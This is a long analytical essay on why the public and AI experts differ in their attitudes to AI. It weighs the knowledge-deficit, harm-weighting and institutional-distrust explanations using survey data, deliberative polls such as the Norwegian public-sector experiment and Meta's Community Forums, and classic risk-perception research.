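Age complicates the link between using AI and viewing it favourably. In Annenberg's summer survey, 37% of adults under 30 were heavy users, compared with 21% of those aged 65 and over, yet 47% of the younger group expected AI to be bad for the country, against 30% of the older one. Comparing only age groups would therefore suggest that using AI makes people pessimistic, while comparing only heavy users with non-users would suggest the opposite. At a symposium in December 2025, according to the Hoover Institution, Representative Ro Khanna suggested that AI's reputation needed work, especially among young and working-class Americans, but the young, at least, already have plenty of exposure to AI.

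A better test would follow the same people as they began to use AI. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, but it published only the average change for the whole group, with no separate figures for those who had started using AI in between. Use is also a poor measure of knowledge, because a person can chat with an AI program every day without knowing how it works. The knowledge figures above are all people's ratings of themselves.

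### A Norwegian experiment

Deliberative polls avoid several of these problems because the organizers supply the information and can compare people who received it with people who did not. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that such polls on other subjects often shift average opinion substantially and measurably increase participants' knowledge.

The clearest experiment on AI took place in Norway in June and September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning about particular government uses of AI increased people's support for them. They drew about 24,000 names at random from the national population register and recruited 207 people, of whom 118 deliberated about AI and 89 about carbon capture and storage. Everyone read a briefing on their topic and then deliberated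 online for five hours (Arnesen, *Enhancing public sector AI*). A change caused only by enjoying the discussion, or by answering the same questions twice, should therefore have appeared in both groups.

Participants considered three decisions that software might help officials make: where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave the welfare agency should invite to a meeting about returning to work, and whom to release from prison on parole. The averages below come from the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), and use a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral.

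| Use of AI | AI group before | AI group after | Control group before | Control group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Parole | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

After adjustment for small changes in the control group, deliberation raised support for all three uses by 0.85 to 1 point, give or take about half a point. On refugees and sick leave, the average participant went from nearly neutral to somewhat supportive of AI. Average support for its use in parole started below neutral and ended above it, though parole remained the least popular of the three. The project also asked administrators about the refugee use, but not the other two. They were better informed and more supportive than citizens, whose views moved toward theirs after deliberation.

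This is the strongest single result for the deficit model on AI, but it has limits. Participants' ratings of their own knowledge of AI rose by only about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and a self-rating can't show whether what they learned was correct. Fewer than 1% of the people drawn from the register took part, and 61% of participants had higher education, compared with 36% of non-participants. The researchers got essentially the same result after reweighting by age, gender and county, but they did not adjust for education.

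The questions were also narrow. A person may decide that software could help place refugees in suitable towns and remain just as worried about fraud or unemployment. And not all information about AI in government makes people like it more. In a separate fAIrgov experiment by Pascal König and Sveinung Arnesen, 4,569 Norwegians judged teachers and officials less warm and less competent when told that these workers used AI in their jobs.

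### Meta's forums on chatbots

The largest deliberative polls on AI have been Meta's Community Forums, run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend considering 38 proposals about how AI chatbots should behave, while a control group of 1,108 only filled in the surveys before and after. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, from 50% to 54% in the United States, 56% to 61% in Germany, 66% to 75% in Spain and 78% to 82% in Brazil. These figures do not subtract any change in the control group.

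Alice Siu, one of the organizers, told CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, that the shift was especially notable among people who had been unfamiliar with AI, as the deficit model predicts. But participants also rated a list of statements about chatbots, and in three of the four countries the statement that gained the most agreement was a criticism. In the United States and Spain, it was that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data, which gained more than 11 points in each country. In Germany, it was that chatbots raise concerns about privacy. In Brazil, the biggest gain was for a benefit, help with creativity. Learning about chatbots seems to have made people more hopeful about AI in general and more worried about some of its faults.

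Some opinions barely changed, including Americans' views on whether chatbots would make students lose the ability to think critically (down 0.7 points) and Brazilians' views on whether chatbots save companies time and resources (up 0.3). Chang and colleagues argue that these opinions also deserve attention, since participants kept them after hearing opposing arguments.

People tended to accept the proposals with conditions. Broxmeyer (2024), writing for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, reported that a majority would let chatbots draw on a user's past conversations if the user knew about it, and that deliberation had raised this support. After deliberating, a majority also accepted human-like chatbots on the same condition. Some answers moved by as much as 20.5%. People who had never used a chatbot began more cautious than those who had, and the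 gap generally narrowed, but users also changed their answers, whereas a simple transfer of knowledge from the informed to the uninformed would have shifted only the non-users.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, looked at this reshuffling more closely, using the 2023 forum and an earlier Meta forum on harassment in virtual worlds. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares pairs of participants to see whether the one who favoured a proposal more before the event still favoured it more afterwards. The correlation is 1 if no pair has changed places, and it falls as more pairs swap. A briefing that pushed everyone two points in the same direction would leave it at 1. In 2023 it was lower among deliberators than among controls on 93% of the questions, so deliberators did more than move together towards a view that the experts supplied.

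The same analysis casts doubt on one of Meta's claims. Broxmeyer said that opinions had often moved towards consensus, and presented this as a sign that the process had worked. But Goyal and colleagues found that the control groups, which did not deliberate, consistently converged when they retook the survey, while deliberators converged on some questions and diverged on others.

Goyal and colleagues also examined what changed participants' views, using transcripts from a 2021 poll of 617 people on US politics and climate policy. Groups shifted towards the positions their members spoke in favour of, and shifted more when the speakers gave good reasons. Introducing new information had no comparable effect. The analysis can't establish cause and the subject was not AI, but the result is some evidence against any theory that explains people's views mainly by missing facts.

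Meta's next forum on AI, in October 2024, was about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. About 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with a control group of about 1,000. According to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants in several countries had a much stronger sense of AI's benefits afterward, and fewer of them thought more proactive agents were intrusive. They still wanted agents to be open about their actions, and preferred choosing what an agent remembered to having it remember by default.

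Participants in that forum understood some facts about AI better afterwards but still struggled with technical points such as hallucinations, the false or nonsensical answers that AI systems sometimes give. This matters for the deficit model because, if people can grow more enthusiastic about a technology while still struggling to grasp one of its main weaknesses, their enthusiasm does not simply reflect how well they understand it.

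### Agents with safeguards

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India for a forum on AI agents, this time with six companies (Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal). The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how participants' views shifted but not by how much. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask for approval before finalizing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted to be told when they were dealing with an agent.

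A person who would let an agent pay a bill, provided she can press a button to approve it first, has accepted that the technology is useful but kept the final decision for herself. This moves her neither towards the optimism of AI experts nor away from it. More facts about the agent's accuracy might not change her mind. Quinnipiac University asked Americans whom they would rely on to read medical scans if AI had been proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted only the human. Wanting both may be sensible, since a second reader can catch different mistakes. But respondents were asked to assume the fact that the public supposedly lacks, and almost none were ready to hand over the decision.

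### The poll on Colorado's AI law

Most of these polls were about how AI products should treat their users, but in October 2025, a month before the agents forum, the Stanford lab held one about the law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes this poll, which asked about the proposals in Colorado's AI Act. The Act covers systems that make or shape decisions about people, as opposed to chatbots. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the Act, before it was narrowed, required both the developers who create such systems and the deployers, the companies that use them, to avoid discrimination. A deployer of a high-risk system also had to assess its impact, warn consumers before using it for an important decision, and explain the decision-making afterwards.

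The poll covered topics including AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, and the legal responsibilities of developers and deployers. This makes it a useful test of the deficit model, because an applicant and a landlord could agree on how often a tenant-screening program makes mistakes and still disagree about who should pay for them.

The national sample had 202 deliberators and 273 controls, and the Colorado sample had 52 deliberators and 67 controls. The lab's announcement describes this design but doesn't report how opinions changed, so the poll is not yet evidence for or against the deficit model. The Colorado sample would probably add little in any case, because with groups that small, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points between the final answers of deliberators and controls could be due to chance. For the national groups, the figure is about 9 points. Comparing each person's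 answers before and after the deliberation would narrow those margins somewhat.

More generally, it is hard to say whether deliberators moved towards experts, because the published accounts of the Meta and agents forums compare participants only with their earlier selves or with a control group. They do not include AI experts' answers to the same proposals. A rise in general optimism brings people closer to the experts in Pew Research Center's surveys, but it does not show whether experts would also want an agent to ask permission before each payment.

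### Who writes the briefing

Organizers of a deliberative poll may be suspected of tilting it through their choice of topic, briefing or experts, and the suspicion is stronger when their partner sells the product under discussion. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta was the first private company to initiate a deliberative poll to collect opinions relevant to its own products. *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among other companies that have commissioned deliberative projects.

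Meta says it develops the educational materials with the Stanford lab and other outside experts, and that "industry experts" answer participants' questions. Meta also picked the countries for the 2023 forum. An advisory committee vetted that forum's briefings, which set out arguments for and against each proposal, and academics and civil-society groups vetted the briefings for the agents forum. One of those groups, the Collective Intelligence Project, was also advising the companies' joint effort, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. The briefings may still have been fair, but a reviewer with no part in the project would have been more reassuring.

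Control groups do not answer this objection, because they can show that the event changed people's opinions but not that a different, equally honest briefing would have changed them in the same direction. To find that out, organizers would have to randomly assign participants to briefings by different authors, such as a company's engineers and a trade union, and compare their opinions afterward.

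The choice of topic may matter more than the wording of the briefings. The 2023 proposals dealt with what chatbots should say, remember and imitate, including whether people should be able to use them for romance. None of the headings concerned jobs, the topic on which the public and experts differ most. Asking participants how a chatbot should behave assumes that there will be one, and participants can appear content with AI because nobody has asked them about the aspects they dislike.

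The people who turn up may also differ from the public. YouGov, the polling firm that recruited for the 2023 forum, draws on opt-in panels. Of the more than 16,000 people it interviewed, a third expressed interest and fewer than a tenth took part. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something like it, less than a year after its release, which suggests they were unusually interested in AI. The deliberators and the controls started from the same pool but may have differed in commitment, since 39% of those invited to deliberate came, while 74% of the controls completed their second survey. The software that moderates the discussions could also put off some sceptics. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, a 2025 survey experiment with 1,850 participants, found that people who see more risk in AI are less willing to join a discussion that AI helps to run.

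The Norwegian experiment is a reason not to dismiss the company forums altogether. The Research Council of Norway funded the project, the participants came from a population register, and support still rose. The company forums also produced some results unfavorable to the companies, such as the growing belief that chatbots are biased.

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the forum with guiding notifications about AI activity, shaping the company's approach to what chatbots remember, and helping a design team choose a more neutral default experience. It describes an "overwhelming consensus" for letting chatbots use past conversations if users know about it, whereas Broxmeyer had written of a majority. The changes Meta lists fit what participants wanted, but it is hard to know which of them it would have made anyway.

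After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to publish more about how it used the results, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab promised to call past participants and tell them (*Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, names no product change. It presents the findings as broad support for personalized AI, which Meta was already planning to build. Meta's page on the agents forum names no change either. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the agents forum underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already the company's priorities. None of these statements mentions a product that a company dropped or delayed because participants objected.

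## The view that the public and experts weigh harms differently

When Quinnipiac University asked Americans to assume that AI read medical scans more accurately than people do, almost none said they would rely on it alone. The public and experts could likewise agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to welcome it, because they might weigh its harms differently.

People can agree on how many deaths to expect from two hazards and still disagree about which is worse. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people a year in separate accidents, and another has a one-in-ten chance each year of killing 1,000 people at once. Both have 100 expected deaths a year (the number killed multiplied by the probability). A person who cares only about expected deaths will find them equally bad. Someone else may find the second worse because it could wipe out a village, or the first worse because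 its victims never agreed to the danger.

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, doubts that voters would give terrorism, nuclear power or crime by immigrants less priority if they knew the true figures. Campaigners against exaggerated fears of these issues usually assume they would. Friedman also objects that much research on attitudes to risk does not separate what people believe from what they want done. In his survey, 3,000 Americans compared 100 life-threatening risks. Their beliefs about which ones killed more people were close to the truth (the correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82) but explained relatively little about which risks they wanted the government to tackle. Their views on which victims most deserved protection, and on what government should do at all, explained more.

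Friedman surveyed only the public. To learn whether experts and lay people differ in this way, psychologists have given both groups the same list of hazards.

### Thirty hazards

The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to work out which risks a society accepts in return for which benefits. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people instead. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, rate 30 activities and technologies. The members generally considered the existing risks too high.

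In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared League members with students, members of the Active Club, a business club, and a small group of risk experts. Each person ranked the 30 items by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item scored 200 was judged 20 times as risky as the lowest.

League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the Active Club ranked it eighth. Experts considered nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing much less risky than the lay groups did, but they rated electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier.

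The team then collected technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. Experts' scores followed these estimates so closely that the team concluded experts equated risk with annual deaths. Lay people's scores correlated only moderately with the estimates.

All four groups also rated the items on nine qualities, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, how familiar it is and how much people dread it. Experts and lay people gave similar ratings, describing nuclear power as involuntary, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, and X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, as much less so. Lay people's risk scores rose with these qualities, but experts' scores had no relationship to any of the nine. The team could predict the scores of League members and students almost perfectly from dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and their own estimates of deaths in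 normal and disastrous years.

The classic evidence that the public and experts weigh harms differently is that they described the hazards alike but disagreed about which features made one risky. In a 1987 review in *Science*, Slovic added the unfair distribution of risks and benefits to the features associated with dread. He argued that laypeople's broader idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts' assessments tend to omit, though whether the law should act on those concerns is a separate question. A National Academies guide to risk controversies also has a section on how laypeople and experts are "solving different problems". If that is right, a program that secretly rejects job applicants could trouble the public more than a count of its mistakes would suggest.

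But the dispute over nuclear power was partly about facts. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later deaths from cancer. It put the odds against such an accident in a given year, with 100 reactors running, at about 2,000,000 to 1. Someone who expects 100,000 deaths could be more frightened than someone who expects 3,300 even if both weigh harms the same way.

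### Sjöberg's objections

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that this line of research had overstated the difference between experts and the public. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, he wrote that researchers had replicated the results many times only because they kept using the same misleading method. By his account, the psychometric model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, a hazard's novelty has little effect on perceived risk, and researchers had measured dread badly and overestimated its effect.

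The near-perfect predictions in *Rating the Risks* do not refute him, because they concern group averages. League members' average score for nuclear power does not show whether any member considered it safe. A formula can predict 30 such averages very well and still poorly predict what one member thinks.

In *Risk Perception* (1998), a review of research on nuclear waste, Sjöberg concluded that attitudes and moral values play a crucial part in how people see risk. But he disputed the idea that lay people have a kind of risk perception that experts lack. He found that experts' views of most risks have the same structure and level as the public's, but that experts judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller.

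CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), from a European research project on culture and disasters, describes one of Sjöberg's examples. In 1994, he and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg found that specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low, but rated radon gas as high as the public did. The nuclear industry is not responsible for radon, so this fits Sjöberg's theory. It also fits the simpler theory that the specialists were only counting deaths, since radon in homes causes many cases of lung cancer.

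Other psychologists doubted the evidence that experts and the public judge risk differently. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups. They found little support for the claim that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic ways that affect how people judge risk. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, added that only one earlier study had tested how accurately experts and the public judge the size of risks, and that its experts were a mixed group of 15.

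### Seventy-one statements about AI

Researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany have made the most detailed comparison for AI. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) presented the first results, and the final article, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026. The figures below come from the revised manuscript of August 2025.

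Each participant rated 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71. Every statement began "In 10 years, AI ..." and ended with a phrase such as "carries out medical diagnoses" or "destroys many jobs". Participants used six-point scales to rate how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it if it came true. The team called this last rating "value". It also asked about risk to society, but dropped the question because people answered it almost exactly as they did the one about personal risk.

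The public sample came from a commercial panel and roughly matched the German population in age, gender, region and social status. The team had 1,100 people left after removing careless and incomplete responses. It found experts through its own contacts and the published email addresses of AI researchers, and kept 119 of them, mostly from Germany. Just under half called themselves experts or recognized authorities in AI, and most of the rest considered themselves well informed. The experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 93 of the experts were men.

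The team converted all ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, so a likelihood of 25 is a little above the midpoint and does not mean a 25% chance.

| Average rating | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

Experts expected more of the developments to happen than the public did, and considered them less risky, more useful and less bad overall. Even the experts rated the developments slightly negatively on average, but this depends on the list, which includes several disasters. The experts' averages are also imprecise because there were so few experts. The 95% confidence interval for their average value rating runs from −14.9 to 7.0.

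The two groups largely agreed on which developments would be better or worse than others. Their value ratings correlated at 0.855 across the 71 statements, though the groups differed widely on some of them.

| In 10 years, AI ... | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Value, public | Value, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47.0 | 79.0 | 16.0 | 60.5 |
| decides on medical treatments | 29.7 | 47.4 | −15.1 | 38.5 |
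| creates many jobs | −30.5 | 16.0 | −4.9 | 44.0 |
| destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 56.5 | −33.5 | 2.9 |
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 90.5 | −66.1 | −92.1 |
| divides society | 42.4 | 43.8 | −40.1 | −78.1 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | −43.4 | −80.8 |

Experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, and on average they rated that outcome very slightly positive. They may have assumed that AI would create other jobs, which they also considered more likely than the public did.

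Experts were much more negative than the public about crime, social division and the end of humanity. Brauner and colleagues write in their manuscript that the public was more negative about social division and extinction, but their table of ratings shows the reverse. Experts' average ratings were generally more extreme than the public's, both positive and negative.

The team used regression to estimate how people's ratings of value related to their ratings of risk and benefit. For the public, each extra point of benefit went with 0.703 more points of value, and each extra point of risk with 0.361 fewer. For experts, the figures were 0.623 and 0.195. Risk therefore counted about half as much as benefit for the public and about a third as much for experts.

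### Splitting the gap

This result seems to show that values drive the two groups apart. To check, it helps to write out the equation, with V for value, B for the benefit rating and R for the risk rating:

V = a + bB − rR

The weight b is how much V changes when B rises by one point, and r is the same for R. The constant a is the value the equation gives when both ratings are zero, the middle of the scale.

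In this invented example, two people differ only in the weight they give risk. Both rate a program for screening job applicants at 40 for benefit and 60 for risk, and for both of them a is 0 and b is 0.6. One gives risk a weight of 0.2, so V is 24 − 12 = 12 and she is mildly in favour. The other gives it 0.5, so V is 24 − 30 = −6 and he is mildly against. They could exchange facts about the program without getting any closer to agreement, because they already rate its benefit and risk the same.

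The real groups differed in their ratings, weights and constants all at once. The experts' constant was −10.1. Brauner and colleagues could not distinguish the public's constant from zero, but it has to be about −3.5 for the equation to reproduce the public's average value. With the study's averages, the two equations are:

Public: −3.5 + (0.703 × −5.2) − (0.361 × 34.7) = −19.7

Experts: −10.1 + (0.623 × 15.3) − (0.195 × 19.3) = −4.3

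The second result is close to the experts' actual average of −4.0 and leaves a gap of 15.4 points to explain. If the public kept its constant and weights but gave the experts' ratings, its value would rise from −19.7 to 0.3, slightly above the experts' own. If the experts kept their constant and weights but gave the public's ratings, their value would fall to −20.1, almost the same as the public's.

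The calculation can also start from the public's equation and replace one part at a time with the experts' figures until it gives the experts' result. How much each replacement changes the result depends on whether the ratings or the weights are replaced first, so the table gives both versions.

| Part of the gap | Ratings change first | Weights change first |
|---|---|---|
| Different benefit ratings | 14.4 | 12.8 |
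| Different risk ratings | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Different weights | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Different constants | −6.6 | −6.6 |
| Total | 15.4 | 15.4 |

In both versions, the different ratings are enough to account for the whole gap, and most of their effect comes from ratings of benefit. That agrees with the American surveys, in which experts and the public differed much more in their hopes than in their fears. The weights widen the gap by 2 to 6 points and the constants narrow it by more, so together they slightly narrow it. How the effect divides between the two depends on where the scale has its zero, but their combined effect does not.

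A gap caused mainly by different weights would persist between people who gave the same ratings, but in these data it disappears.

There is also some doubt that the weights differ at all. The figures of a half and a third come from comparing people, where those who saw more risk across their 15 statements valued AI less. Brauner and colleagues also compared statements, to see whether riskier ones received lower values. In that analysis, the weight on risk was nearly the same for the public (0.504) and for experts (0.483). Risk counted about 70% as much as benefit for the public and 60% as much for experts. The ratings again accounted for more than the whole gap.

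Brauner and colleagues' statistical test does not resolve whether the public and experts weigh risk differently. They pooled the two groups in one equation and added a marker for which group each rating came from. The marker can show that one group gives higher values than the other at the same ratings of risk and benefit. To show that the groups weigh risk differently, the equation would also need a separate risk weight for each group.

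### What a rating contains

People in the Aachen study rated the risk to themselves and were not told whose benefit to consider. The gap in ratings therefore need not come from differences in information, even though a rating looks like an estimate of how harmful or useful something is.

A robotics researcher and a warehouse worker might agree on every fact about a new sorting system, including that it will cut costs and replace 30 of the warehouse's 100 workers. The researcher might rate it at 50 for benefit and −10 for risk. The worker, who could be one of the 30, might rate it at −20 for benefit and 60 for risk. In the public's equation, these invented ratings give a value of about 35 for the researcher and about −39 for the worker. Because both people have the same weights, the calculation would attribute the whole difference to their ratings, even though they have the same information.

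For the statement that AI "threatens my professional future", the public's average risk rating was 15.1 and the experts' was −13.3. Both groups were probably right, because people in each were rating the risk to their own careers.

People also seem to have factored likelihood into their risk ratings. Experts gave the destruction of humanity a risk of 30.7, far below the 74.4 they gave to AI that "knows everything about me". They probably rated extinction lower because they considered it very unlikely, not because they thought it would be less harmful than losing their privacy. A risk rating can therefore combine how likely people think a harm is, how severe they think it would be and how much it would affect them personally, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

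People's general like or dislike of AI may also affect their ratings. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic described how people who see a technology as useful tend to see it as safe, even though many useful things are dangerous. In the Aachen data, the correlation between a person's risk and benefit ratings was −0.64 for the public and −0.30 for experts. Someone who dislikes AI may call it risky, useless and bad without weighing its risks against its benefits. The public's equation explained 82% of the variation in value, compared with 55% for experts. That better fit may partly reflect a single feeling behind all three of the public's answers.

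### Personal stakes, income and gender

If people's ratings partly reflect their personal stakes, experts and the public should differ most where their stakes differ most. Pew Research Center's surveys broadly fit this pattern. The two groups were far apart on whether AI would benefit them personally, and they differed more on job loss than on any other harm listed. In Quinnipiac University's poll, richer Americans were more optimistic, which could be because they know more about AI or because they have less to lose. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

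Gender complicates the comparison further. Pew found that female experts were much less hopeful than male experts about AI's effect on the country. In the Aachen study, 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public, and the main comparison did not adjust for gender or age. Rowe and Wright had found the same problem in older research. Some of the apparent effect of expertise could come from comparing a group of mostly younger men with the general public.

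The link between gender and perceived risk is hard to interpret. In 1994, James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported that white men in the United States rated a wide range of hazards as less risky than white women or non-white men and women did. Most of this "white male effect" came from about 30% of the white men, who gave very low ratings. They tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative than other people, and to trust institutions more. A biological difference between the sexes would not explain why non-white men answered much as women did.

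### Cultural cognition

Dan Kahan found that the people who scored best on science literacy were the most divided about climate change. He argues that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they belong to, which he calls cultural cognition. He places those values on two scales. One runs from hierarchy, the view that society should have clear ranks and roles, to egalitarianism. The other runs from individualism to communitarianism, the view that society should look after its members' welfare. People who admire private enterprise have a reason to doubt that industry is dangerous, because admitting it would invite restrictions on something their community respects, while people who blame industry for inequality have a reason to believe it is dangerous.

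In 2007, Kahan and several colleagues, including Slovic, used this theory to explain the white male effect. They found that the men who were most sceptical about risks held strongly hierarchical and individualistic views. On this account, the men were protecting activities that their standing depended on.

A later experiment is closer to the case of AI because it concerned a technology that most people knew little about. In 2009, Kahan and colleagues surveyed Americans about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Among participants who received no information, people with different cultural values had similar views of its risks and benefits. The other participants all read the same short, balanced account of both. In this group, hierarchical individualists became more likely to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, and egalitarian communitarians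 became less likely to.

Cultural cognition makes it harder to separate values from information. In the equation for V, differences in values should appear in the weights b and r. But if people's values influence what they believe, they will also change the ratings B and R, and the resulting differences will look like differences of fact. The Aachen figures therefore count against the idea that the public and experts would give the same ratings but weigh them differently, though they don't show whether values had already affected the ratings.

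No one can yet tell how much cultural values matter for views of AI. The Aachen team did not measure them in either the public or the experts. *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) does report that demographics and personality influenced how the same 1,100 members of the public rated AI. In the United States, at least, expectations of AI do not yet follow party lines as views of climate change do.

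Experts also have identities to protect. A researcher who has spent ten years building medical AI has reasons besides the evidence to believe that it will help patients. Sjöberg's theory would predict that AI experts play down the risks of AI but see other hazards much as the public does. Researchers could test this by asking AI experts and members of the public of similar age, gender and income to rate both AI and hazards unrelated to computers.

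The experts in Aachen judged AI more harshly than the public did on some points. They considered it far more likely that AI would favour certain groups of people (66.7 against 13.0), and they rated that outcome as worse. They also thought it more likely that AI would supervise people's behaviour in public, and rated that prospect more than twice as negatively (an average value of −51.0 against the public's −21.9).

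## The view that the public distrusts those in charge

People may also judge AI by who will run it. Suppose a hospital and an insurance company use the same program to predict which patients will need expensive care. The hospital calls those patients in early, while the insurer raises their premiums. A patient could reasonably welcome the first use and fear the second, even though the program is equally accurate in both. Some of the public's pessimism about AI could be pessimism about the companies and governments that run it.

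### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

The best-known study of this idea is about Cumbria, in north-west England, after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986. Rain washed radioactive caesium from the explosion onto the Cumbrian hills. The British government first said there was no danger to health. In June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected area, and its scientists expected the contamination to fall within about three weeks. It did not, and the last restrictions in Cumbria ended only in 2012.

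The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described their experience in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). The scientists' forecast had failed because they assumed the caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, which bind it and keep it out of plants. In the hills' acid, peaty soil it stayed mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it.

The farmers could not have corrected the chemistry, but they knew about sheep. In one trial, scientists spread bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, on fenced plots and grazed sheep there. Farmers warned that animals used to open hills would lose condition in a pen. The scientists went ahead and later abandoned the trial for that reason. Farmers also doubted the official advice to feed the sheep straw, because they had never known a hill sheep to eat it.

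Many of the farmers also lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, where the Windscale reactor fire happened in 1957. They suspected that some of the caesium predated Chernobyl. Officials said the mix of isotopes ruled this out, but according to Wynne, scientists later attributed only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl and the rest to sources including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests.

Wynne argued that the farmers had understood the scientists well enough. They lost confidence because the scientists had been too certain, had ignored what farmers knew about their own land, and had spoken for a government that farmers already suspected of hiding things. More facts from the same officials would not have restored their confidence.

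The case applies less well to a national opinion poll. In 2002, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans pointed out that the farmers were experts on hill sheep, though they had no formal qualifications. The closest equivalent for AI would be a nurse who notices that a hospital's warning system keeps flagging the wrong patients. Most people who answer polls about AI have no such knowledge, so their distrust needs a different explanation.

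### Relying on trust

In a 2000 study, the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked people to rate the risks and benefits of various technologies and activities, and to say how much they knew about each one and how far they trusted the authorities responsible for it. When people knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities saw less risk and more benefit, but when people knew a lot, trust and perceived risk were hardly related. Siegrist and Cvetkovich concluded that people use trust as a substitute for knowledge they lack.

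In Pew Research Center's surveys, the public was only slightly more likely than experts to lack confidence in AI companies, so distrust alone cannot explain why the public was so much less hopeful. But the same distrust may matter more to people who have no other information to rely on, which could explain how it separates the public from experts. An expert who doubts a company's account of its model may be able to test the model, whereas most people can only decide whether to believe the company.

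This theory fits Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, in which distrust of AI's leaders accompanied excitement about AI among people who said they knew a great deal about it.

### Companies, government and scientists

By September 2026, 74% of Americans had told Quinnipiac University that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Of all respondents, 45% had no trust and 3% had a lot. Semafor reported a similar result from a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, in which 27% of adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Secrecy may contribute to this distrust, since 76% thought companies were not open enough about how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

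A poll by CBS News (2026) in May gives a better idea of what people suspect. It asked what AI companies were trying to do by encouraging people to use AI, and respondents answered yes or no to each of four aims:

- replace human workers: 78% said yes
- give themselves more power: 78%
- make scientific and medical advances: 71%
- make tasks easier for people: 68%

Because 78% and 71% add up to 149%, at least 49% of respondents must have said that companies wanted both power and scientific advances. These people may worry about AI because they expect it to work and think companies want it for power. This could also help explain why jobs divide the public and experts so sharply. A forecast that new jobs will replace the old ones may not reassure someone who believes that companies are promoting AI to do without workers.

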